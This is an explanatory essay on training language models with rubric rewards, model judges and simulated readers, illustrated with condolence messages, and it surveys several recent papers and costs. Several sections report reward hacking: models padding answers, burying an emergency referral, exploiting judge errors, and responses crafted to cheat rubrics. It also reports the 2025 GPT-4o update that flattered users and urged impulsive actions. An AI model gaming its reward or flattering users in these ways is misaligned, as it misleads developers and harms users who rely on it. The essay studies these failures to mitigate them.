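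They compared having the judge mark each criterion separately, with the formula combining the marks, against having it read the whole list and give a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a list, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is also marked by GPT-4o-mini using rubrics, so the larger gain may partly reflect training for that judge. The 7% is better evidence because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

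A judge that rates each condolence message as a whole could mark down the lasagne message for its tone despite its four ticks. But if it gives the message 7 out of 10, nobody can tell how it reached that score. Separate marks show which criterion the judge got wrong, but with four criteria, 10,000 replies need 40,000 marks. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a compromise for pairs, in which the judge uses a single call to mark both responses on every criterion and then name an overall winner. This leaves a record of the marks, but the winner may not be the response with more of them.

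A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They report HealthBench scores after training with four kinds of reward.

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One rating, using a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The judge saw the reference answer in the top row, and the model that wrote the rubric saw it in the bottom row. The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Rubrics written by human experts scored 34.8%, about the same as the model's best.

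Condolences have no reference answer, so the left-hand column is the closer comparison, though still a distant one. A medical rubric can require a particular dose of sodium bicarbonate, which a judge can check for without needing taste. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, so their results don't show that a list of criteria would help as much with a eulogy.

They also found that the weights hardly mattered. Training without the importance labels gave 38.8%, against 37.2% with the full rubrics, while keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. A developer might therefore gain more from looking for missing criteria than from debating whether naming the loss deserves a 3 or a 4. With only four criteria, however, changing one weight reversed the order of two condolences, so short rubrics may be more sensitive to the weights.

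### A model that marks its own work

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics outside medicine and science when it trained its K2 model. Kimi's announcement of K2 (2025) cites writing a research report as an example of a task that no program can verify. For such tasks, K2 writes several responses and then compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some of the criteria are general, such as clarity. Others forbid particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of request.

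During training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers. It hopes that a critic that gets better at recognising correct mathematics will also get better at judging essays. This makes sense for the parts of an essay that depend on reasoning, such as whether a conclusion follows. It's much less clear why it would help with tone, because correct answers to mathematics problems contain no information about what comforts a grieving reader.

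Self-preference is less of a concern here because K2 writes every response in the comparison, so it can't favour its own responses over another model's. But K2 may have the same blind spots as a critic that it has as a writer. If it doesn't identify "may your memories bring you peace" as a stock phrase, it will keep writing and approving it. Moonshot also acknowledged that its rules may favour confident answers where more tentative ones would be better, which is a problem in messages to the bereaved.

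### A new rubric for every prompt

Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each prompt. The same is probably true for condolences. "Is personal" leaves the judge to decide what counts as personal, whereas "mentions her father's complaints at funerals" can be checked against the daughter's message. *QUBRIC* (2026) produces such criteria by having a model compare a stronger and a weaker response to the same prompt. Each criterion describes something the stronger response does well and the weaker one lacks, in enough detail that the judge needs no knowledge of its own. But if the stronger response is merely longer or more polished, the criteria will describe its length or polish.

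Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, built a whole training process for writing around such rubrics. A language model, Qwen3-32B, constructs each rubric in three steps:

1. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, at least half of them specific to it.
2. It merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, so that no quality counts twice.
3. For each remaining quality, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance, each covering two points on a scale.

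The reward is the points a response earns divided by the maximum possible. If the scales start at 1, a quality with five levels is worth up to 10 points and one with eight levels is worth up to 16. The quality with eight levels therefore counts for 60% more, although nobody decided that it was more important.

The model being trained, called the writer, receives the rubric before it writes a response. It first learns to imitate good examples. To create them, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write five responses to each of 15,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest rubric score. The writer then goes through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts. A second small model learns to write rubrics for new requests so that users don't have to.

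The smaller of two writing models, with 4 billion parameters, improved from .681 to .863 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests for which a model scores the responses. Zhao and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the process.

| Training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | .681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | .725 |
| Imitation, rubrics written in one step | .719 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | .766 |
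| Imitation, rubrics written in three steps | .816 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | .863 |

Before reinforcement learning began, rubrics written in one step were no better than no rubric, so the quality of the rubric matters. Using the rubric as a reward added .047 whether or not it was written in one step, about a quarter of the total gain of .182. Most of the rest came from good examples and from showing the writer the criteria.

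The trained writer keeps that last advantage during the test, because it receives a fresh rubric with every request and competing models do not. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had other models revise their finished drafts using rubric-based feedback, without further training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp improved from .796 to .864 when it revised with criteria from the small rubric-writing model, matching the trained 4-billion-parameter writer. A fair part of the improvement may therefore come from telling a model what a grader is likely to look for.

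Four human experts also scored the texts without knowing which model had written them, and the small writer's average rose from .546 to .708. This is good evidence that the texts met the criteria better. But the experts used the same criteria, scale and formula as the model judges, so their scores don't show whether a reader who had never seen the criteria would enjoy the texts more. On HelloBench, another writing test, the method raised the small writer's overall score from .641 to .700 but lowered its summary score from .736 to .685.

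### Testing the rubric itself

A developer can test a rubric before training on it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a judge with a rubric as a measuring instrument that changes whenever someone edits the criteria. They put it through four tests:

1. **Is each criterion well formed?** Three models check whether it measures a single thing, avoids contradicting itself, can be judged from the text, and is concrete and clear about when it applies. "Kind and brief" would fail, because a reply can be one without the other.
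2. **Are the scores reliable?** The researchers compare different judges, repeated runs of one judge, and scores under reworded versions of the same criterion.
3. **Does the rubric fit the preference labels?** A judge using it should pick the response labelled as better. The researchers also check how often the criteria apply and how many separate qualities they measure.
4. **Can a bad response get a high score?** One model writes responses designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. If the judge gives such a response at least 7 out of 10, another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether it really is a cheat.

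They applied these tests to rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four sets of paired chatbot responses. People labelled the preferred responses in three of the sets, and a language model labelled them in the fourth, UltraFeedback. Their method uses a model to identify what distinguishes the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs, then merges the thousands of answers into about 20 criteria. No method came first on all four tests.

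Judges using the criteria from Roy and colleagues' method picked the preferred response in 65.0% of new pairs. Accuracy was limited partly because the method prioritised criteria on which responses often differ, regardless of which response was preferred. Many pairs differ in length, for example, but the longer response may be preferred in only half of them. Roy and colleagues then used the original pairs to keep only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, and accuracy rose to 68.6%.

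However, the repaired criteria only brought the judges back to about the level they reached with no rubric. Judges averaged 68.7% with no rubric, 65.1% with the original criteria and 68.5% with the repaired ones. These averages cover five of the six combinations of judge and prompt format, leaving out one in which the judge often failed to answer in the required form without a rubric. On UltraFeedback, the original criteria cut one judge's accuracy from 82.0% to 73.4%. A rubric might still be worth having for the record it leaves, but a developer should always compare it with just asking "Which reply is warmer?"

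Having the judges score each criterion before giving a verdict helped only when the criteria were good. With the repaired criteria, it raised the three judges' accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points. With the original ones, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points, presumably because the judges gave more weight to the wrong things.

In the fourth test, which produced the most worrying figures, 46.4% of the attempts to cheat succeeded with the original criteria. Roy and colleagues reduced this to 36.0% by rewriting the criteria with a fixed set of edits. One edit adds a clause about what not to reward, and another caps the score of any response with a fatal flaw. For the condolences, the developer might write "Offers specific help. Do not reward an offer that gives the bereaved person a deadline." This would rule out the lasagne example, but the developer would need another clause for the next cheat.

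Agreement between judges barely changed, with alpha falling from .531 to .519. Accuracy didn't improve either. It was 64.9%, so the 68.6% and 36.0% figures come from different versions of the rubric. When the researchers applied both repairs to the same criteria, about 38% of attempts still succeeded.

A rubric can also be easy to cheat even when judges using it agree closely. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, two of the other methods produced rubrics with nearly the same agreement between judges (alpha of about .81), but attempts to cheat succeeded 30% of the time with one and 69% with the other. This can happen because the researchers measured agreement on ordinary responses, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. Three judges may agree about every normal condolence and still all accept one that repeats the father's name in each sentence. Training can produce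 such responses without any attacker, because it makes high-scoring responses more common.

The exact rates are rough, partly because models attacked the rubrics, scored the responses and made the final check. When people reviewed 42 high-scoring responses, they disagreed with the checking model on 6 of the 22 it had called cheats, judging them genuine. A better attacker would also find more ways to cheat. The comparisons between rubrics are probably more reliable than any single percentage, because every rubric was tested with the same three models.

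### A simulated reader

A developer can replace a list of what a good reply contains with a model that plays the person receiving the reply and reports how that person feels. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used these reports as rewards for training a chatbot to give emotional support, and called them "verifiable emotion rewards".

Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the chatbot has to discover. For the condolence project, this might be a widow who says she is behind with her thank-you cards and secretly wants someone to tell her that she needn't send them. After every message from the chatbot, the simulator, DeepSeek-V3, reasons about how the message would make this person feel. It writes down her thoughts, changes an emotion score between 0 and 100, and composes her answer. The conversation ends after at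 most ten turns, or earlier if she reaches her goal or her score falls to zero. If e_T is the score at the end, then

reward = e_T / 100

Suppose the widow's score starts at 40. "Have you tried making a list?" lowers it to 30, and "Nobody is waiting for a card from you" raises it to 70. If the conversation stops there, the reward is .70. A conversation in which her score rose steadily from 40 to 70 would get the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that the first chatbot briefly made her feel worse.

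This has advantages over a rubric. The simulator judges a whole conversation, in which the right reply depends on what came before. The hidden intention also gives the score a definite basis, because the scenario's writer has decided what the widow needs. And the developer can create one widow who believes in heaven and another who doesn't, so that "She is with God now" raises one score and lowers the other. A single rubric would have to treat the sentence the same way for both.

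Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on 500 scenarios. Its average final score on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2025, scored 82.4. The share of Qwen's conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Qwen's scores on two other tests fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions.

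The best version had to write out its thoughts before each message. Without this step, the same training method produced a score of only 61.7, and models tended to settle on safe lines such as "I'm here for you".

But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the jump to 79.2 shows that the model learned to please DeepSeek-V3's simulation of a person in distress. Wang and colleagues also built a more reserved simulated user that accepts fewer of the chatbot's approaches. The table gives the average final emotion scores of the models that write out their reasoning.

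| Simulated user in training | Tested on the standard user | Tested on the stricter user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Stricter | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Training with the stricter user gave worse results on both tests, perhaps because a chatbot that nearly always fails early in training gets little indication of what to try next. The top row matters more for interpreting the score, because it shows the same chatbot losing almost 20 points, from 79.2 to 59.6, when the simulated user's instructions change. Neither score is the correct measure of its empathy, because nobody has established which simulated user is more like a real one.

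The reward is checkable only in a limited sense. Another researcher could rerun the simulator on the same conversation, compare the scores and read the reasoning behind each change. This would reveal a bug or an unstable score, but not whether the simulator had misjudged how a widow would feel, because no real widow took part in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the emotion score correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This makes the score more credible as a measure of ordinary conversations. But a score like this can track empathy less well once a chatbot has trained over thousands of conversations to raise it.

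Changes in the chatbot during training hint at what the simulator rewards. The chatbot praised the user much more often and made more use of techniques that the researchers call deep empathy, which include restating the user's problem. Advice remained rare. The usual template for AI-written empathy also begins by restating the situation, so the simulator may be rewarding the template. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a move towards genuine empathy, and it may be, but they used DeepSeek-V3 both to identify the techniques and to score them.

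To test a simulated reader, the developer could show 200 condolence replies to bereaved people and ask each person whether the reply made them feel better or worse. The simulator would get the same replies, along with a short description of each reader. Its answers should match the readers' answers as well as the readers' answers match one another, which is also the standard for a model judge. The developer should then repeat the comparison with replies written after training, since those are most likely to score well with the simulator but not with real readers.

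## What happens to a model trained on these labels?

A model tends to learn whatever its judge overrates. It writes several replies to each message, and training favours those the judge scores above the group's average. Over thousands of prompts, the model can make a fixed habit of something the judge only slightly overrates.

### How the score and the quality come apart

At first, the score and the quality usually rise together. An untrained model's replies vary a lot, and even a poor judge can tell a kind one from a rude one. Once most replies are decent, more of the remaining difference in score comes from the judge's errors. If a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and both follow normal curves, then the share of a reply's lead that reflects real quality is on average

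variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose that early in training, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 1 / 1.25 = 80% of the variance in the judge's scores. If the standard deviation of quality later shrinks to 0.25 and the judge's error stays the same, that share falls to 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 20%, and training mostly reinforces the judge's mistakes.

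Quality falls, rather than just improving more slowly, when the thing the judge overrates also makes the reply worse. If the judge gives extra credit for every consoling sentence, the model will add a fourth and a fifth, and the remark about the sandwiches will get lost among them. Continuing to train after higher scores stop meaning better replies is called over-optimisation.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reports this curve for Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained on rubrics for medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, so it was affordable only for these checks. The model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while its score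 from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak.

Claude's grades can be wrong too, but a judge that was only stricter would have produced a lower curve of the same shape. The researchers acknowledge that a judge whose errors changed along with the answers could produce a fall. However, the answers suggest that the fall was real, because late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

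### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A response can get a score it doesn't deserve because the judge credits a criterion that the response fails, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues measured these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in the marks came from the judges.

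At each check, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the cheaper judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent new successes were marking errors. The judges accepted one half of a two-part criterion, inferred things that the response never stated, or gave credit for something related to the criterion that didn't meet it. In a condolence message, for example, a judge might mark "names her father and recalls something about him" as met when the reply only names him, or "offers specific help" as met when the reply says "I'm here for you". GPT-4o-mini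 made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, so it seems sensible to split two-part criteria whichever judge is used.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared responses from before and after training in the medical run with the better judge. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A more accurate judge can't fix this mismatch, because the trained responses did meet more of the rubric's criteria.

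The rubrics probably caused this by mostly rewarding additions. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it can be bloated or misleading. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since nobody retrained the model with more balanced rubrics. The four-part condolence rubric is better balanced, with three of its eight points for avoiding stock phrases and excess length, but the lasagne message still gets full marks.

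The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how probable the same model finds them when it can't see the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ln P(response | prompt) − ln P(response | prompt and rubric)]

As the gap approaches zero, the model writes as if it had been given the rubric. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' rubric score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect problems the rubric omits.

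### Making up for the criterion that matters

Even a rubric with good criteria lets a response compensate for failing the most important one by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on medical rubrics. Over a full training run, the model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

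The researchers could predict this before training the model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. The condolence developer could run the same test by deleting the line about the sandwiches, adding the words "grief counselling" and checking whether the score goes up.

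Their remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups, each of which earns its points only as a whole. For example, the developer could group naming the loss (3 points) with offering specific help (2 points). Scored separately, an offer of help always adds 2/8 = .25. In the group, if the two criteria are independent, it adds on average

(5/8) · P(the reply names the loss)

Offering dinner earns the model an average of .125 points if it mentions the death in 20% of replies, and about .56 if it does so in 90%. The model therefore gains little from offering dinner until it has learned to mention the death. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points, such as "gives the bereaved person a deadline".

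| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The rewritten groups recovered

(36.8 − 26.0) / (54.1 − 26.0) ≈ 38%

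of the loss. Halving the length limit recovered almost none of it, so long answers were a symptom more than the cause. A single rating for the whole list worked as well as the groups, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one overall rating made a better reward than separate marks. But every trained version in the table did much worse than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied those criteria, though it agreed with physicians' own marks almost as well as the average physician did.

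### Hiding criteria and attacking the rubric

The remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gain in medicine, with a smaller model, was 3 points. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the gains in medicine could be due to chance.

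Hiding criteria slows the decline but hardly raises the peak. In the science run without hiding, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with hiding. A developer who can run a good judge every 20 steps would therefore do better to stop at the peak. The method also keeps at least three criteria, so it could hide only one of the four in the condolence rubric. If a rubric contains the same requirement twice, hiding each criterion half the time removes both copies in only a quarter of steps. The researchers got better results by hiding similar criteria together.

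In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's loopholes before training starts. One model writes a response that gets full marks despite a serious defect, like the lasagne message. Another model then revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new wording. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the preferred response in 77.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The pairs covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety, but not fiction or poetry.

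### Does rubric training damage writing too?

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and science, where an answer can be factually wrong, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on dialogue and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored responses to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria, such as whether a response deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material.

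| Domain | Untrained score | Change with a weighted sum | Change with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training improved the model's writing even with the ordinary weighted sum. Two model judges that saw no rubric also chose the trained model's writing in at least 98% of the pairs they could decide. Rubric training therefore doesn't necessarily ruin prose.

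The paper does not establish the reason. The untrained model scored lowest in writing, so it had the most room to improve there. The judges may also rate elaborate prose higher than readers do, as Llama did when it gave AI stories near-perfect marks. No human readers compared the texts, and the general criteria do not cover originality or feeling. One criterion is whether a response separates supported claims from uncertain ones, which is poorly suited to judging a short story.

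Judges without a rubric aren't neutral either. On the science answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in about 90%. DeepSeek seems to have given more weight to the trained answers' completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna to their extra length.

A condolence message may be more like the medical cases than like a story, because one thing matters most and no number of kind extras makes up for leaving it out. This is a guess based on the structure of the task. Nobody has trained a model on condolence rubrics and asked bereaved people about the result.

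### The flattering ChatGPT update

A model over-optimised for tone has already been released to the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

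A small change in the weight on predicted thumbs-ups can make training encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.1 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.3 higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If predicted thumbs-ups have a weight of 0.2, the flattering reply's total is lower by 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04, and training discourages it. With a weight of 0.5, its total is higher by 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, and training encourages it.

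The clicks may have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A widow might click thumbs-up on a reply that agrees she should sell the house this week, then regret the sale a month later, but the label would still record only her initial approval.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage were encouraging. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases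 over such concerns even when the metrics look good. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so it remains unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Training for warmth may also make a model less accurate, even when nobody rewards flattery. The study that trained five models on warmer versions of chatbot replies has since appeared in *Nature* as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers tested the models on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and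 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would have done this by training three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but the average effect only fell to 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

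Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, with either the original chatbot replies or warm rewrites of them. The table shows their results, averaged over the three models, for the tests that both studies used.

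| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on ordinary chat did about as much damage as training on warm chat. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the short factual questions used for testing. When they trained instead on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, these three scores changed by no more than 3 points in any model, even when all the answers were warm.

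Both studies could be right. Shi and colleagues used small models and nearly ten times as many conversations, so their models were more likely to forget things regardless of tone. The cold-style control used larger models and lighter training, and tone did make a difference there. Llama-8B, the one model in the first study that clearly lost general knowledge, was not part of that control.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that training for warmth can do harm. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, training on uniformly warm answers lowered honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. Training on answers whose tone matched the task, such as direct answers about mathematics and warm ones about grief, lowered honesty by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised it by 20 in the third. In a single small run that rewarded empathy directly,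 factual recall and honesty fell as empathy rose. The sycophancy test couldn't show much harm, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time before this training.

Neither study tested models from late 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The condolence developer can measure it directly, since bereaved people also ask factual questions. If a widow writes that she hasn't slept since the funeral and thinks it's safe to double the dose of her late husband's sleeping tablets, a kind reply has to contradict her. The developer could ask the model a few hundred questions like this, with and without the sadness and the false belief, to see whether training for warmth has made it less likely to contradict users.

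### Why the outputs start to sound alike

In creative work, the usual complaint is that trained models keep producing the same few ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) traces part of this to the labels. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may choose the more typical of two equally good texts. The researchers call this typicality bias and report finding it in existing preference data.

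Its effect follows from the formula for the ideal outcome of training, in which π₀ is the model before training and β keeps the new model close to it. If q is the real quality of a text, α the strength of the bias, and the reward q + α · ln π₀, then

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β)

Suppose the untrained model compares grief to waves 60% of the time, to weather 30% and to an unpaid bill 10%, and that all three comparisons are equally good. Without the bias, training would leave these shares unchanged. With the bias, if α/β is 1, training squares the shares and rescales them, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. If α/β is 4, waves rise to 97% and the bill falls to about one in 8,000. A slight preference in each label can therefore remove nearly all the variety, especially when β is small and training moves the model far from where it began.

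Models from different developers also converge on the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the results fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. The researchers also found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well on responses where people's tastes differed. A developer who uses such judges to reward variety may therefore not get much variety.

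Typicality bias is unlikely to be the only cause. Models share much of their training text and often learn from one another's outputs, which could produce the same two metaphors without any raters. Rubrics can also narrow a model's range. Late in the science run in *Rubric Dropout*, the average entropy of the model's word choices was .295 with a fixed rubric and .347 when half of the criteria were hidden at each step. A model applying written criteria assigned the rewards in that experiment, so the narrowing didn't depend on a rater preferring the familiar text in a pair.

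Ordinary labels can't show that a model repeats itself across replies, because each rater sees one text or one pair at a time. "Grief comes in waves" may be correctly labeled warm every time a different widow reads it, and a model that sends it to all of them will still score well. To detect the repetition, the developer has to compare many replies, for instance by generating 50 to the same message and counting the different ideas in them. Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. They ask the model for several responses and the probability of each, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response directly.

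### Learning from writing that experts chose

Training on expert taste can also work very well. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on acclaimed authors' complete works, trained writers came to prefer its excerpts to human ones. The books had no ratings, but publishers and critics had already selected their authors. The model learned by imitating finished texts, so it had no score to exploit.

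*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains a similar comparison. Besides using rubrics as a reward, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate responses that had each scored best out of six on a rubric. On the physicians' criteria, imitation raised the score from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas reinforcement learning with a weighted sum lowered it to 26.0. On two writing tests the methods were about equal, at 63.9 and 64.6 on one and 35.5 and 35.0 on the other. The examples may have been better than anything the small model could write by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. However, imitation lowered the score on a hard science test by 5 points, and by 12 in a larger model, while reinforcement learning raised both scores.

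For the condolence project, the developer could ask bereaved people for letters they have kept and train on those. Nothing would score the model's replies, so it couldn't gain anything by padding them or repeating a name. It would still pick up whatever most of the letters had in common, including "I'm so sorry for your loss".

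## What does human judgement cost, and how can a dataset be audited?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid each judge $75 for every ten pairs of excerpts compared for writing quality, or $7.50 a pair. Three trained writers judged each pair, so an expert label cost $22.50. At that rate, labels for 10,000 pairs would cost $225,000. Judging which excerpt was closer to an author's style took longer because the judge also had to read the original. Each judge received $100 for ten of these pairs, so a label from three writers cost $30.

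These rates are only a rough guide to the price of condolence labels. The judges read texts longer than a condolence reply and had to explain each choice, and bereaved readers wouldn't need a degree in fiction to label replies. But finding people who have recently lost someone and treating them with some care would also cost a developer money.

### The price of a model's verdict

A model judge charges by the token. Suppose each comparison takes 800 tokens of input, for the instructions, the bereaved person's message and two replies, and 200 tokens of output, for a short reason and a verdict. The developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 10,000 pairs cost

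10,000 × 2 × (800 × $10 + 200 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $360

The table adds two cheaper models from the same price list. It also includes crowd workers, assuming each earns $15 an hour and spends two minutes on a pair. The hourly rate is illustrative rather than quoted, and it excludes the platform's fee.

| Who labels 10,000 pairs | Cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained writers | $22.50 | $225,000 |
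| Three crowd workers (assumed pay) | $1.50 | $15,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, both orders | 3.6 cents | $360 |
| GPT-6 Sol, both orders | 0.72 cents | $72 |
| GPT-6 Luna, both orders | 0.036 cents | $3.60 |

OpenAI halves the Astra price for batch work that can wait, which brings $360 down to $180. A judge that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would raise the cost to $2,160. Long rubrics add little if the provider stores the repeated text. A 3,000-token rubric sent with all 20,000 comparisons is 60 million tokens, or $600 at $10 per million. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for stored text on Claude Fable 5.1, so the same rubric would cost about $15, plus a little for storage.

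The 100,000 GPT-4 judgements in *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. In the example, an Astra verdict costs 1.8 cents and a Luna verdict about 0.02 cents.

At these prices, a developer may be tempted to hire a crowd of models. But judges that make the same mistakes add little information. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, a panel of k judges is worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

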